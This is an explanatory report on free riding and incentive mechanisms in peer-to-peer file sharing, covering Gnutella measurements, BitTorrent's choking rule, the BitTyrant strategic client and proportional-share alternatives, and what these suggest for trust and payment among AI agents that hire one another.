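# Lessons from peer-to-peer incentive failures for cooperation among autonomous AI agents

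## File-sharing swarms, AI agent networks and the free-rider problem

A peer-to-peer network is a group of computers that provide a service to one another instead of relying on a central server. From about 2000, millions of people used such networks to exchange music, films and software. Nobody owned a whole network, so nobody could order participants to contribute, and many took files and gave nothing back. Designers wrote rules to make contributing worthwhile, some users found ways around them, and researchers measured what happened. Networks of AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that plan and act for their owners, now raise a similar problem, because one person's agent can hire a stranger's agent and no single party controls both.

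### One file in a swarm

The owner of an ordinary website pays for a server to send each visitor a separate copy of a file. In a peer-to-peer network, each computer, or peer, both uses and supplies the network's resources. Feldman and Chuang point out in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems* that traditional system design assumes obedient users, who follow the protocol even when departing from it would suit them better. That assumption is doubtful when a network consists of thousands of machines with different owners.

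BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, is the most relevant network here. To distribute a 400-megabyte file, a publisher first makes a torrent file, a small file that contains the large file's name and length and the address of a tracker, the server that sends peers a list of who else is exchanging the file. BitTorrent cuts the large file into about 1,600 pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte each. The torrent file also lists a hash for each piece, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the piece. The publisher puts the torrent file on a website and starts a seed, a peer that has the whole file and only uploads.

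A user who wants the file opens the torrent file in a client, the program that connects the user to the network. The client contacts the tracker and receives a random list of other peers. All the peers exchanging the file make up its swarm, and those still downloading are leechers. According to *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003), a new leecher picks its first piece at random, because it has nothing to offer yet and a rare piece would arrive slowly. After that it requests the pieces that the fewest of its neighbours have, which keeps any piece from being lost if the seed leaves. Each time a piece arrives, the client checks it against the listed hash and, under *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification* (Cohen, 2008), announces it to every peer it is connected to. A leecher therefore becomes a supplier after its first quarter of a megabyte, and once it has all 1,600 pieces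 it is a seed for as long as its user leaves the program running.

To send a 400-megabyte file to 1,000 people, a central server would have to upload 400 gigabytes. In a swarm, the original seed has to upload at least one complete copy, and the leechers can in principle send one another the rest. But as Cohen notes, the total download rate in a swarm must equal the total upload rate, and downloaders frequently stop uploading as soon as they finish.

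### Why free riding pays

Uploading uses part of a user's connection and brings the user nothing in itself, so users are tempted to free ride, which means using a network's resources while contributing little or nothing. For the simulations in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) assumed that receiving a file adds 7 to a peer's payoff and sending one subtracts 1. If two peers each hold a file that the other's user wants, the payoffs are as follows, with peer A's first in each cell.

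| | Peer B serves | Peer B ignores the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Peer A serves** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **Peer A ignores the request** | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A's payoff is 1 higher if it ignores B's request (7 instead of 6, or 0 instead of −1), and the same is true for B. If both ignore requests for this reason, each gets 0, although each would have got 6 if both had helped.

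Repeated meetings can make serving the better choice. Suppose that after each exchange there is a probability *w* that the same two peers will deal with each other again, and that each stops serving the other for good once the other refuses. Serving every time then has an expected value of 6 + 6*w* + 6*w*² + …, or 6/(1 − *w*), while refusing brings 7 once and 0 ever after. Serving is better whenever 6/(1 − *w*) is greater than 7, so with these payoffs any chance of meeting again above 1/7 is enough to support cooperation. Tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other side did last. BitTorrent's upload rule is a variant of it.

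Inside a swarm, *w* can be high, because the same few peers may have hundreds of pieces to trade. In a big network where every request goes to someone new, it is close to zero. Feldman and colleagues simulated the difference. A third of their players always served, a third never did, and a third reciprocated on the basis of their own past dealings; over time, players switched to whichever strategy seemed to score best. With 60 players, the average score per round settled at 3.7 out of a possible 6. With 120 players it fell to 0.5. Doubling the population was enough to wreck cooperation, since each player now met the same partner half as often. (The smaller group fell short of 6 even though its free riders had died out. Reciprocating players sometimes refused one another, because they knew nothing of what the other had done for third parties.)

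### How much free riding there was on Gnutella

Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, had no rules about uploading. It also had no central index. A peer sent its search to its neighbours, they passed it on to theirs, and any peer with a matching file could answer. Its design made it a good place to see what people do when nothing rewards contribution.

Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, modified a Gnutella client to log the messages passing through it and ran it for 24 hours over a weekend in August 2000. Of the 33,335 peers in their final count, 66% shared no files. Allowing for peers behind firewalls raises this to the often-quoted "almost 70%". The top 1% of peers offered 37% of all the files, and the top 20% offered 98%. Even among 11,585 peers that shared files, 63% never answered a search that the monitoring client saw. Adar and Huberman could see what each peer offered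 but not what it downloaded, so their free riders are peers that gave nothing, regardless of how much they downloaded.

Five years later, Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005) reported in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* that the share of free riders had risen from 66% to 85%, while the top 1% of peers still served almost half of all files. They collected their data over one week in 2004 by joining the network as an ultrapeer, one of the better-connected peers that relay searches for others, and reconnected periodically to widen the sample. In *Monitoring Challenges and Approaches for P2P File-Sharing Systems*, Hughes, Walkerdine and Lee speculate that the growing number of copyright prosecutions may have caused the increase in free riding.

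The 85% figure is famous, and I-would-not-lean-on-it-too-hard territory.

The supposed rise in free riding on Gnutella from 66% to 85% is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests, because another measurement from about the same time found much less free riding among the peers it reached. In June 2005, Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005), in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, used a fast crawler to map some 2.2 million Gnutella peers and then asked each one for its list of shared files. Of the 410,512 peers they reached, only 15% shared nothing. However, they could not reach over 80% of the peers, many of which were behind firewalls. The free-rider share in this crawl would reach about 85% only if practically every unreached peer shared nothing. This study and the one that found 85% sampled the network differently and about a year apart, so neither refutes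 the other.

Adar and Huberman also warned that free riding might make the network collapse, because the few generous peers would become overloaded and be easy targets for lawsuits. The network had not collapsed by mid-2005. Zhao and colleagues put the number of simultaneous users at around 2 million, three times as many as a year before. The mathematical models in *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* likewise imply that a network can work well with a lot of free riding.

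Feldman and Chuang describe a model in which a system with free riders can either collapse or survive. Each user has some level of generosity and contributes if it exceeds the current burden of contributing, which is the inverse of the fraction of users who contribute. The burden is 2 if half of them contribute and 10 if a tenth do, so each user who stops contributing raises it for the rest. The system collapses if the population's generosity is below a certain level, and above that level it survives despite its free riders.

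### Six conditions that make cooperation hard

Feldman and colleagues list six features of peer-to-peer networks that cause trouble for strategies like tit-for-tat. Two of them, large populations and high turnover, make repeat meetings rare. A network could have more than 100,000 users at once, with an average stay measured in minutes. A third, asymmetry of interest, can prevent peers from repaying each other directly even when they stay. Suppose A needs a file from B, B needs one from C, and C needs one from A. All three gain if everyone serves, but no peer receives anything from the one it served, so a peer that consults only its own records has no reason to serve anyone.

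Under direct reciprocity, a peer serves those who have served it. Sharing records lets peers use indirect reciprocity too, serving those who have served others, so B serves A because A has served C. But B then depends on C's report, and C can collude with A by vouching for it when A did nothing. If identities can be created freely, a peer with a bad record can return under a new name (whitewashing), and one party can run many names at once (a Sybil attack). A traitor is a peer that earns a good record honestly and then exploits it, or loses it to someone who hijacks the identity. The longer good behavior counts toward a peer's record, the more reputation a traitor can build up and exploit.

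Another difficulty in the model is that a refusal often leaves no trace. A Gnutella peer that ignored a search looked exactly like a peer that did not have the file, so others could not tell that it had refused and could not retaliate.

### An AI agent hires a stranger

Suppose a small importer's AI agent needs a summary of a contract in Portuguese but can't produce a good one itself. It looks in an agent registry, a public list that gives each agent's identity, the services it claims to offer and sometimes its ratings. The best-studied registry standard is ERC-8004, which launched in January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Each entry can link to a file that lists the agent's services and network addresses, and a companion registry stores scores from earlier clients (Xiong, Li and colleagues, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026).

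The importer's agent picks a candidate and sends it the job through A2A (Agent-to-Agent), Google's protocol for messages and tasks between agents. The hired agent may open the document and run a translation program through MCP (Model Context Protocol), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools. Payment goes through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request as part of making it, usually in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. Card networks are a poor fit because a fixed fee of 30 cents would far exceed a five-cent payment. Afterwards, the importer's agent can post its own score. A2A and MCP define how two agents communicate but don't establish whether either should trust the other.

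Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registered identities across 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. On Base, one of these blockchains, they found 11.64 million x402 payments in 30 days. The payments were small, totalling about $639,000, or an average of five and a half cents each. There were 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, though these are blockchain addresses, and one party can hold many.

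The registry figures should be discounted even more heavily. Of the 173,473 agents that Xiong and colleagues found on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared any service. That is roughly 12,000 agents, and declaring a service doesn't prove that an agent provides it. Public ledgers also miss what agents do for one another on private platforms. Still, on this evidence, open hiring between agents does happen automatically in the second half of 2026, but its economic value is tiny.

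Most of the six conditions carry over. Asymmetry of interest is probably stronger than in a swarm, where every leecher wants the same file. An agent that summarises contracts will seldom need anything its client can supply, which is why payments are used. The goods also differ. Wang, You and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* that a hash can verify a piece of a file, but no test that simple exists for an agent's work. They add that an agent can stay reachable but lose the ability or permission to do what it advertised, and that choosing a bad partner can leak private data, whereas in file sharing it usually meant a corrupt file or a slow download.

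Payment does not remove the dilemma, because either the buyer must pay first or the seller must deliver first. Among 377 problem reports from agent software projects, Jin and colleagues found nine about payment, including cases in which a server delivered finished work even though the payment had failed. The projects usually fixed this by blocking delivery until the money arrived. That protects the seller, but the buyer now pays before seeing the work, and a seller that does not expect to meet this buyer again has the same reason to skimp on the work as a Gnutella user had to share nothing.

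## How BitTorrent peers decide whom to serve

A BitTorrent leecher measures how fast each of its neighbours is sending it data and uploads to the fastest of them. This is a very simple form of direct reciprocity. It requires no payments or shared record of past uploads, because each peer relies on its own measurements rather than on reports from others.

### The ten-second round

A peer may have connections to 80 others, but it uploads to only a few at once. As Cohen explains, TCP, the internet's standard method of regulating transmission speed, copes badly with many simultaneous uploads. In BitTorrent's vocabulary, choosing a neighbour to upload to is unchoking, and stopping is choking. Legout, Liogkas and colleagues, in *Clustering and Sharing Incentives in BitTorrent Systems*, describe how the official client of 2005 made the choice. Every ten seconds, a leecher's client went through these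 steps:

1. It listed the leechers that wanted a piece it had, in order of how fast each had been uploading to it. It left out any that had sent nothing for 30 seconds.
2. It unchoked the fastest on the list (three of them, if it had four upload slots) and choked the rest.
3. It gave the remaining slot to a neighbour picked at random, regardless of what that neighbour had contributed. This is the optimistic unchoke, and a new neighbour got it every third round.

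Suppose a leecher has four slots and can upload 40 kilobytes per second (KB/s). Five neighbours want its pieces, and they have been sending it 30, 12, 9, 8 and 0 KB/s. The first three get the ranked slots, and one of the other two gets the random slot. The leecher divides its capacity equally among the open slots, so each neighbour it serves gets about 10 KB/s. The neighbour that sent 30 KB/s therefore gets no more than the one that sent 9, and the one that sent 8 has the same chance of getting the random slot as the one that sent nothing.

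According to Cohen, the ten-second interval gives a new transfer time to reach full speed, and the 30-second interval also gives the neighbour in the random slot time to start sending something back. The client measures speed as an average over the last 20 seconds. Earlier versions used long-term totals, which worked poorly because the value of bandwidth changes quickly as peers come and go. The drawback of the short average is that a peer that uploads generously for an hour gets no credit for it half a minute after stopping.

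Without the random slot, a peer would never learn that a neighbour it isn't serving could be a better partner, and a newcomer with no pieces would never get its first one. Cohen's specification makes new connections three times as likely as others to get the slot first. (Free riders could live off these slots too, and some clients did so deliberately.)

Seeds need a different rule because they download nothing, so they have no download speeds by which to rank peers. In older clients, seeds favoured the peers that downloaded from them fastest, which benefited free riders with good connections. From version 4.0.0, seeds running the official client served leechers in turn, so each leecher got about the same amount of service regardless of how much it contributed.

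The rule for leechers is still in use. The *choker* package, published on pkg.go.dev in March 2026, fills its slots every ten seconds and reserves one for an optimistic unchoke. The number of slots varies by client, and libtorrent, a library that many clients use, adjusts it automatically.

### What an upload capacity of 100 KB/s buys

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007), in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, worked out what a peer can expect in return for its uploads. They modelled a version of the official client that opened more slots on faster connections and filled two of them at random. Three formulas carry most of the model:

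```
active(r) = floor(sqrt(0.6 r)) − 2
split(r)  = r / (active(r) + 2)
p(P, Q)   = 1 − (1 − S(r_P))^active(r_Q)
```

Here *r* is a peer's upload capacity in KB/s, active(*r*) is its number of ranked slots, 2 is its number of random slots, and split(*r*) is the speed at which it sends to each neighbour it serves. "Floor" means rounding down. For a capacity of 100 KB/s, the square root of 60 is about 7.7, which rounds down to 7. The peer therefore has five ranked slots and two random ones, and it sends about 14 KB/s (100/7) on each.

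The third formula gives the probability that peer Q will reciprocate when peer P uploads to it. *r_P* and *r_Q* are their capacities, and *S*(*r_P*) is the share of all peers that send no faster per connection than P does. The chance that any one rival beats P is then 1 − *S*(*r_P*). P misses out only if rivals that beat it fill every one of Q's ranked slots, so the formula raises this chance to the power of active(*r_Q*) and subtracts the result from 1. If Q has five ranked slots, the probabilities work out like this:

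| Share of peers that P outbids | Chance that Q reciprocates |
|---|---|
| 10% | 41% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 99.999% |

P only has to be faster than the slowest of five rivals, and a peer of average speed for the swarm nearly always is.

Piatek and colleagues put speeds they had measured on the real network into the model and found that reciprocation was practically certain above about 14 KB/s per connection. Our peer with a total capacity of 100 KB/s sends roughly that much on each connection. A peer sending 100 KB/s per connection could cut its rate to 15 KB/s and lower its chance of reciprocation by only 1%, while cutting further, from 15 to 10, would lower it by about 40%. By the formula, a peer that sends 100 KB/s per connection has a total capacity of 6,000 KB/s and serves 60 connections at once. About 85% of that upload does almost nothing to increase its chance of reciprocation.

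(Rounding produces an odd result here. A peer with 106 KB/s has seven slots and sends 15.1 KB/s on each. With 107 KB/s it has eight slots and sends only 13.4, so a slightly faster connection can make each neighbour less likely to reciprocate.)

In the same model, once reciprocation is nearly certain, a peer's expected download speed is roughly its number of slots multiplied by the average speed at which other peers send on one connection. The number of slots grows with the square root of upload capacity, so a peer that uploads four times as fast can expect to download only about twice as fast.

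### Tit-for-tat or an auction

Cohen described the rule in 2003 as a variant of tit-for-tat, with the optimistic unchoke corresponding to cooperation on the first move. In his later specification, he called it "tit-for-tat-ish", which is more cautious. Most researchers called it tit-for-tat until Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argued in *BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008) that this label was wrong.

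In this model, each peer auctions its upload bandwidth every round. The bids are the speeds at which neighbours sent it data in the previous round. A peer with *s* slots gives 1/*s* of its bandwidth to each of the *s* − 1 highest bidders, however much they bid, and the same share to one other neighbour chosen at random.

The difference changes what a self-interested partner should do. It does best against tit-for-tat by cooperating every time, but against BitTorrent's rule it should find the lowest bid that still wins and offer no more. In the example with 40 KB/s to share, the neighbour sending 30 could drop to just over 8 and keep its slot, and the neighbour sending 8 could win a slot by sending slightly more. Piatek and colleagues built a client, BitTyrant, that searches for the lowest winning bid. Levin and colleagues proposed replacing BitTorrent's rule with one that divides the bandwidth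 in proportion to the bids.

Legout, Urvoy-Keller and Michiardi (2006), in *Rarest First and Choke Algorithms Are Enough*, had already defended the rule against several proposals to make it stricter. Under these, a peer would stop serving any neighbour that had received too many more bytes than it had sent back. But many home connections download faster than they upload, so a strict balance would limit their users' downloads to their upload speed even when other peers had spare capacity. A seed couldn't apply such a balance because it downloads nothing. Legout and his colleagues suggested two looser tests of fairness, that a leecher that uploads faster should download faster and that a seed should give every leecher equal time, and they judged BitTorrent fair by both.

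Levin and colleagues judged it unfair because a peer that gives more to a particular neighbour may get nothing more from that neighbour. I think both findings can be right, since one is about a whole download and the other about a single auction. A fast uploader can do better overall by winning slots at more peers, or at faster ones, even though the winners of each auction get equal shares. Still, "auction" describes the incentives better than "tit-for-tat". A peer can send a neighbour less and get just as much back, provided it stays above the lowest winning bid, whereas under literal tit-for-tat it would get less.

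### Faster uploaders finish first, if the seed is fast

Legout and colleagues tested whether peers that upload more also download faster. They set up 40 leechers and one seed to exchange a 113-megabyte file on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. Thirteen leechers could upload at up to 20 KB/s, fourteen at up to 50 KB/s, and thirteen, like the seed, at up to 200 KB/s. All the leechers joined at once, had four slots each and left as soon as they finished. Modified clients logged every message and unchoking decision.

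Over 13 runs, peers mostly served others of similar speed. Slow peers tried to trade with faster ones, but they gave medium peers a total of about 502,000 seconds of ranked slots and got about 274,000 back, because a medium peer could usually find a better partner. The fast leechers finished soon after the seed had sent out one full copy of the file, about 650 seconds in, which was the earliest they could have finished. The medium leechers took considerably longer, and the slow ones longer still. Except at the beginning and end of a run, the leechers used nearly all their upload capacity.

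When the researchers halved the seed's upload limit to 100 KB/s, the groups disappeared and most leechers finished at about the same time, however much they had uploaded. The fast leechers copied each new piece among themselves before the seed could release the next one, so most of the time they had no new pieces to trade. They used their spare capacity to upload to slower peers instead. This helped the swarm, which still used most of its upload capacity, but the fast leechers got nothing in return.

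In these experiments, a higher upload limit led to a faster download when the seed was fast. But no leecher adjusted its uploading for its own benefit, so the results don't show whether a cleverer client could have downloaded just as fast while uploading less.

*Modeling and Performance Analysis of BitTorrent-Like Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Qiu and Srikant, 2004) models users who choose their own upload speeds. It proves that uploading at full capacity is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can do better by changing speed alone, if peers fall into large enough groups whose members have the same upload capacity. With four ranked slots, a group needs at least six members. If one member slows down, at least five others remain at full speed and can fill their slots with one another, so the slower peer loses its place among them and has to trade with a slower group.

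The proof makes strong assumptions. Every peer knows every other peer's upload speed, wants something from all of them, and splits its upload equally. Download capacity is unlimited, and users would never accept even a slightly slower download to save a lot of uploading. Without the large groups, there may be no equilibrium. For example, if six peers have different connection speeds and four slots each, any five can fill their slots with one another, so each peer only needs to avoid being the slowest. The slowest gets nothing and may as well cut its upload to almost zero. The others can then cut theirs to just above that, but this lets the slowest overtake one of them, so the speeds never settle.

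### How much uploading brought nothing back

Piatek and colleagues found that real swarms didn't reach the full-capacity equilibrium. Over 48 hours in April 2006, their measuring client joined many swarms and observed 301,595 internet addresses in 160 countries. It waited for each peer to optimistically unchoke it, then estimated the peer's upload capacity from the data that arrived.

The researchers could also compare upload and download speeds for 63,482 peers. They worked out each peer's download speed from how often it announced a new piece. Peers that sent the measuring client about 250 KB/s were downloading at only about 150 KB/s in total. Their total upload speed was probably higher than 250 KB/s, because a peer normally serves several neighbours at once. The model had predicted that these peers would download at over 200 KB/s, so the shortfall was larger than predicted.

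The likely reason is that most people used clients with fewer slots than the model assumed. Only 2% of peers ran the official client. The most popular client, Azureus, had 47% of users and suggested four slots by default. A peer that divides 100 KB/s among four neighbours gives each 25 KB/s, well over the roughly 14 KB/s needed to be nearly sure that a neighbour will upload in return.

Piatek and colleagues call this surplus altruism, though the term doesn't imply a motive, since most of these users had probably never thought about their slot settings. They compare the effect to a progressive tax, with fast peers contributing and slow ones benefiting. Very slow peers also added to the surplus. They almost never won a ranked slot, so their uploads got them next to nothing in return, although random slots still let them download more than they uploaded.

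Fast peers also lose out because they take a long time to find each other. In the modelled client, a peer tries two new neighbours every 30 seconds, and two other peers try it. If one peer in 20 is fast enough to be a good match, the chance of meeting at least one good match among these four is about 19%, and finding one takes nearly three minutes on average. A peer with 6,400 KB/s has 59 ranked slots to fill this way, and Piatek and colleagues calculated that it would transfer more than 4 gigabytes before filling them. That is ten times the size of the 400-megabyte file in the earlier example, and most downloads would finish long before that point.

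This also explains why Legout and colleagues saw peers sort themselves by speed so well. Each speed group contained about a third of their leechers, so peers could easily find others of similar speed, but in the swarms of 2006, very fast peers were rare.

### Which AI agents could trade this way

BitTorrent's rule depends on peers having pieces that each other need. Leechers fetch the rarest pieces first, so any two of them usually hold different parts of the file. Legout, Urvoy-Keller and Michiardi measured this with a client that joined 26 live swarms between June 2005 and May 2006. In about 80% of the swarms, the typical neighbour had pieces their client needed nearly all the time, and in 90% their client had pieces the typical neighbour needed. The exceptions were mostly new swarms whose seed had not yet released every piece, the same condition that removed the reward for uploading on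 PlanetLab.

The rule also works only if peers interact repeatedly, so that a peer can drop a partner that stops sending, and if each side can measure the result for itself. A leecher can count the bytes it receives and check each piece against its hash. It can also rank all its neighbours on a single scale, bytes per second.

The importer's agent meets none of these conditions when it hires a stranger to summarise a Portuguese contract. It can't even judge the summary, because it lacks the skill it is hiring the stranger for.

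Two agents that collect public web pages for different owners are a much better fit. Each can use pages the other has already fetched, they can exchange thousands of them in small batches, and either can download a few pages again to check that the copies are accurate. Agents that swap readings from their owners' weather stations could do the same, provided each has some stations near the other's for comparison. In both cases, an agent could start with a small batch, then give more to the partners that supplied the most usable data.

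Agents that lend each other spare computing time are in nearly the same position as BitTorrent peers, since each can count the finished jobs and rerun a sample to check them. But they may need help at different times. If one lends on Monday and wants the favour returned on Friday, a rule based only on the last 20 seconds won't work, and the pair would need a longer record of who owes what.

A regular buyer and seller don't each need to want what the other has, because the buyer pays with money. Repeat business between agents is at least plausible. The Base payment counts in the previous section average almost 700 payments per buyer address in 30 days, though they don't show how many went to the same seller. The deciding condition is then what the buyer can measure. An agent that buys exchange rates every minute can compare them with another source and leave a bad supplier at once, but one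 that buys legal advice may not discover a mistake for years.

A peer must also be able to try out a stranger without giving away much. At 14 KB/s, a peer uploads about 430 kilobytes during a 30-second optimistic unchoke, roughly a thousandth of a 400-megabyte file. Agents that trade web pages can make an opening offer that small. An agent that writes contract summaries would have to give away a useful part of a summary, and a client that needed only one summary would have no reason to come back.

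## Clients designed to upload less and download faster

Under BitTorrent's rule, a peer that narrowly wins a slot gets as much as one that wins it by a wide margin. Piatek and colleagues built BitTyrant to find out how much a single user could gain from this. It is a strategic client, meaning it follows the normal protocol but chooses its actions to benefit its own user. They based it on the popular Azureus client, hoping people would adopt it.

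### How BitTyrant spends its upload capacity

An ordinary client divides its upload capacity equally among its slots, but BitTyrant treats the capacity as a budget. For each neighbour it keeps two estimates: *u*, the upload speed that the neighbour requires before it will reciprocate, and *d*, the speed at which the neighbour then sends data back. Every ten seconds, BitTyrant goes through these steps:

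1. It ranks its neighbours by *d*/*u*, the download speed it gets per unit of upload.
2. It works down the list, sending to each neighbour at speed *u*, until its capacity runs out.
3. It updates the estimates. If a neighbour has reciprocated for three rounds, BitTyrant cuts that neighbour's *u* by 10%. If a neighbour took data and sent none back, BitTyrant raises its *u* by 20%. For neighbours that did send something, the measured speed becomes the new *d*.

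Take a BitTyrant client with 40 KB/s to spend and four invented neighbours:

| Neighbour | *u* (KB/s) | *d* (KB/s) | *d*/*u* | Capacity left after serving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 30 |
| B | 12 | 24 | 2.0 | 18 |
| C | 15 | 18 | 1.2 | 3 |
| D | 16 | 12 | 0.75 | not served |

BitTyrant uploads a total of 37 KB/s to A, B and C and, if its estimates are right, downloads at 72 KB/s. An ordinary client with four slots would send 10 KB/s to each neighbour. Only A would reciprocate at that rate, so the client would soon be downloading at only 30 KB/s, plus whatever it got through other peers' random slots.

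Suppose A now reciprocates for the third round running and C for the first, while B sends nothing. A's *u* falls to 9 and B's rises to 14.4, so the same three neighbours will cost 38.4 KB/s in the next round. A's *u* keeps falling as long as A keeps reciprocating. If A refuses at 8.1 KB/s, BitTyrant goes back up to 9.7, and in this way it stays close to the lowest price that A accepts. (A binary search would home in on the price faster, but Piatek and colleagues rejected it because peers come and go so quickly that any upper and lower limits soon go out of date.)

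If a neighbour has never sent it anything, BitTyrant estimates *d* from how often that neighbour announces new pieces, assuming that a peer that downloads quickly probably uploads quickly too. The estimate tends to be too high, so BitTyrant is more likely to try these neighbours. This can help it find the few peers that are much faster than the rest.

BitTyrant also connects to more peers than most clients, which keep 50 to 100 connections. In the model, a very fast peer might need to trade with several hundred others to download as fast as possible, so BitTyrant requests as many peers from the tracker as it can, as often as it can. The extra messages raised its overhead from 0.9% to 1.9% of the data received.

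### Faster downloads in 114 live swarms

Piatek and colleagues tested BitTyrant in 114 popular swarms, typically with 300 to 800 peers. They ran BitTyrant and an unmodified Azureus client in each swarm at the same time and capped each client's upload at 128 KB/s. In the median swarm, BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast as Azureus. A quarter of its downloads finished at least twice as fast.

BitTyrant didn't always download faster. In its worst swarm, it found only three peers that sent more than 10 KB/s per connection, while Azureus happened to find eight. A client can typically ask the tracker for more peers only every 15 minutes, and the download took about that long, so BitTyrant never recovered from its bad start. In 12 other swarms, the two clients finished within 10% of each other. Piatek and colleagues suspect that many of these swarms were new and had slow seeds, which hold back every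 leecher, whatever its strategy.

Since both clients had the same upload cap, this test shows that BitTyrant downloaded faster but not that it uploaded less. According to the University of Washington's *BitTyrant* page, the released version always used its full upload capacity, even when the extra uploading was unlikely to help its user. The researchers withheld the surplus only in experiments.

### When every peer uses BitTyrant

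Piatek and colleagues ran these experiments on 350 PlanetLab computers with a 5-megabyte file. PlanetLab could not match the fastest real connections, so they scaled the file size and speeds down to a tenth. A peer with 100 KB/s in these tests represents one with about 1,000 KB/s in a real swarm.

First, every peer used BitTyrant and contributed all its capacity. Downloads were faster than with Azureus, although the researchers had expected them to slow because fast peers would finish early and leave. Fast peers need many connections to use their full capacity, and BitTyrant filled those connections sooner, so more of the swarm's total capacity was in use from early on.

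Then they capped the fast peers at 100 KB/s, the point beyond which more uploading had hardly speeded up a peer's own download. The average download time for a slow peer rose from 314 to 733 seconds, and for a peer with 100 KB/s it rose from 108 to 190. (The lower figures come from separate runs that measured single clients in a swarm without the cap, so the cap may not explain the whole increase.)

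Both experiments used the same bidding algorithm and differed only in what peers did with their surplus upload capacity. Once a fast peer has won every slot worth winning, its own download takes about as long whether it uploads the surplus or withholds it. Slow peers depend on that surplus because they win few slots. The peers with 100 KB/s also did worse, although they uploaded as much as before.

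This can happen even when a user isn't stingy. BitTyrant can rank its connections across several swarms on a single list, so a fast peer that is downloading several files will move its spare upload capacity to the connections that give the most in return. That user's total download speed rises, while slow peers in each swarm receive less.

Levin and colleagues used about 110 PlanetLab computers to test swarms between the extremes of one BitTyrant user and all BitTyrant users. BitTyrant users had their fastest downloads when they were a small minority. As their number grew, more of them competed to upload just enough to the same peers to get data in return, which raised the upload rate they needed.

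Two connected BitTyrant peers can also slow each other down. Suppose each sends the other 10 KB/s. After three rounds, both cut their upload speed to 9 KB/s. *d* and *u* have fallen together, so the ratio is still 1 and gives neither peer a reason to disconnect. The cuts can continue until the connection carries almost no data. Piatek and colleagues proposed that BitTyrant peers should recognise each other and switch to a stricter tit-for-tat that gradually raises both speeds.

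Researchers disagree about whether the released program did this. Levin and colleagues wrote that it did, and found that a swarm using only BitTyrant downloaded faster than one using ordinary BitTorrent. Carra, Neglia and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of BitTorrent Swarms to Greedy Peers*, examined the source code and reported that the feature was missing. In their simulations, a swarm of BitTyrant peers without the feature was much slower than an ordinary one. The claim that everyone benefits when all peers use BitTyrant and none withhold capacity is therefore less certain than the first PlanetLab result suggests.

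### Better bids or more neighbours

Carra and colleagues also questioned where the gain for a single user came from. They simulated swarms of 350 peers sharing a 50-megabyte file, with upload speeds drawn from Piatek and colleagues' measurements. When the other peers ran an older client with four ranked slots and one random slot, BitTyrant finished sooner, as in the original study. But it performed less well when the researchers stopped it from collecting extra neighbours.

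BitTyrant had no advantage when the other peers ran a newer client, whose number of upload slots grows with the square root of its upload capacity. A peer with 5,000 KB/s gives each neighbour 1,000 KB/s if it has five slots, but only about 90 KB/s if it has 56, as it would under the newer rule. BitTyrant therefore gains much less by winning one of those slots with a small upload.

The bidding also worked badly in the simulations. BitTyrant found some fast neighbours but later dropped them, and its uploads to many others eventually kept stopping and starting. Early in a download, a fast BitTyrant peer uploaded up to 25 times as many pieces as an ordinary client would have, because it served so many neighbours at once. Adding one such peer to a swarm of older clients made downloads faster for everyone else.

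In a swarm of older clients, BitTyrant users finished about 22% sooner than the others when they made up 3% of the swarm. Their advantage was smaller when they made up 20%, and gone at around 30%. Among newer clients, they had no advantage at any share, and average download times rose as BitTyrant spread. They also gained nothing in a test on about 300 PlanetLab computers, though most of those machines had fast connections, unlike the peers in a typical swarm.

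Sherman, Nieh and Stein (2009), in *FairTorrent*, found the same problem in live swarms. BitTyrant allowed 500 connections by default and Azureus only 50. Sherman and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons ignored this difference and so overstated BitTyrant's advantage. In their own tests, they gave every client the same limit and joined 40 large swarms for 1,500 seconds each. PropShare, in the table below, is the client that Levin and colleagues built.

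| Client | Average download speed with 50 connections (KB/s) | With 500 connections (KB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Azureus | 43 | 72 |
| PropShare | 42 | 95 |
| BitTyrant | 46 | 94 |

Raising the connection limit in Azureus increased its speed by about two thirds. With 50 connections, BitTyrant's bidding added almost nothing, but with 500, BitTyrant was still about 30% faster than Azureus. The bidding therefore probably helped when BitTyrant had hundreds of peers to choose from, and Carra and colleagues may have dismissed it too quickly. But most of BitTyrant's advantage over a standard Azureus seems to have come from connecting to more peers.

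### Rewarding each peer in proportion to what it sent

More slots make it less profitable to underbid but don't remove the reason for doing so. Levin and colleagues proposed a rule that does. A peer with upload capacity *B* looks at what each neighbour sent it in the previous round and gives neighbour *j* this much:

```
share of j = B × (amount j sent) / (amount all neighbours sent)
```

The earlier example had a peer with 40 KB/s to give and five neighbours. The two rules treat them as follows:

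| Neighbour sends (KB/s) | Gets under BitTorrent's rule | Gets under proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 20.3 |
| 12 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 0, or 10 with the random slot | 5.4 |
| 0 | 0, or 10 with the random slot | 0 |

If the first neighbour cut its upload from 30 to 9 KB/s, it would receive about 9.5 KB/s under proportional share instead of 20.3. Every cut in upload reduces what a neighbour receives, so there is no longer a lowest winning bid to search for.

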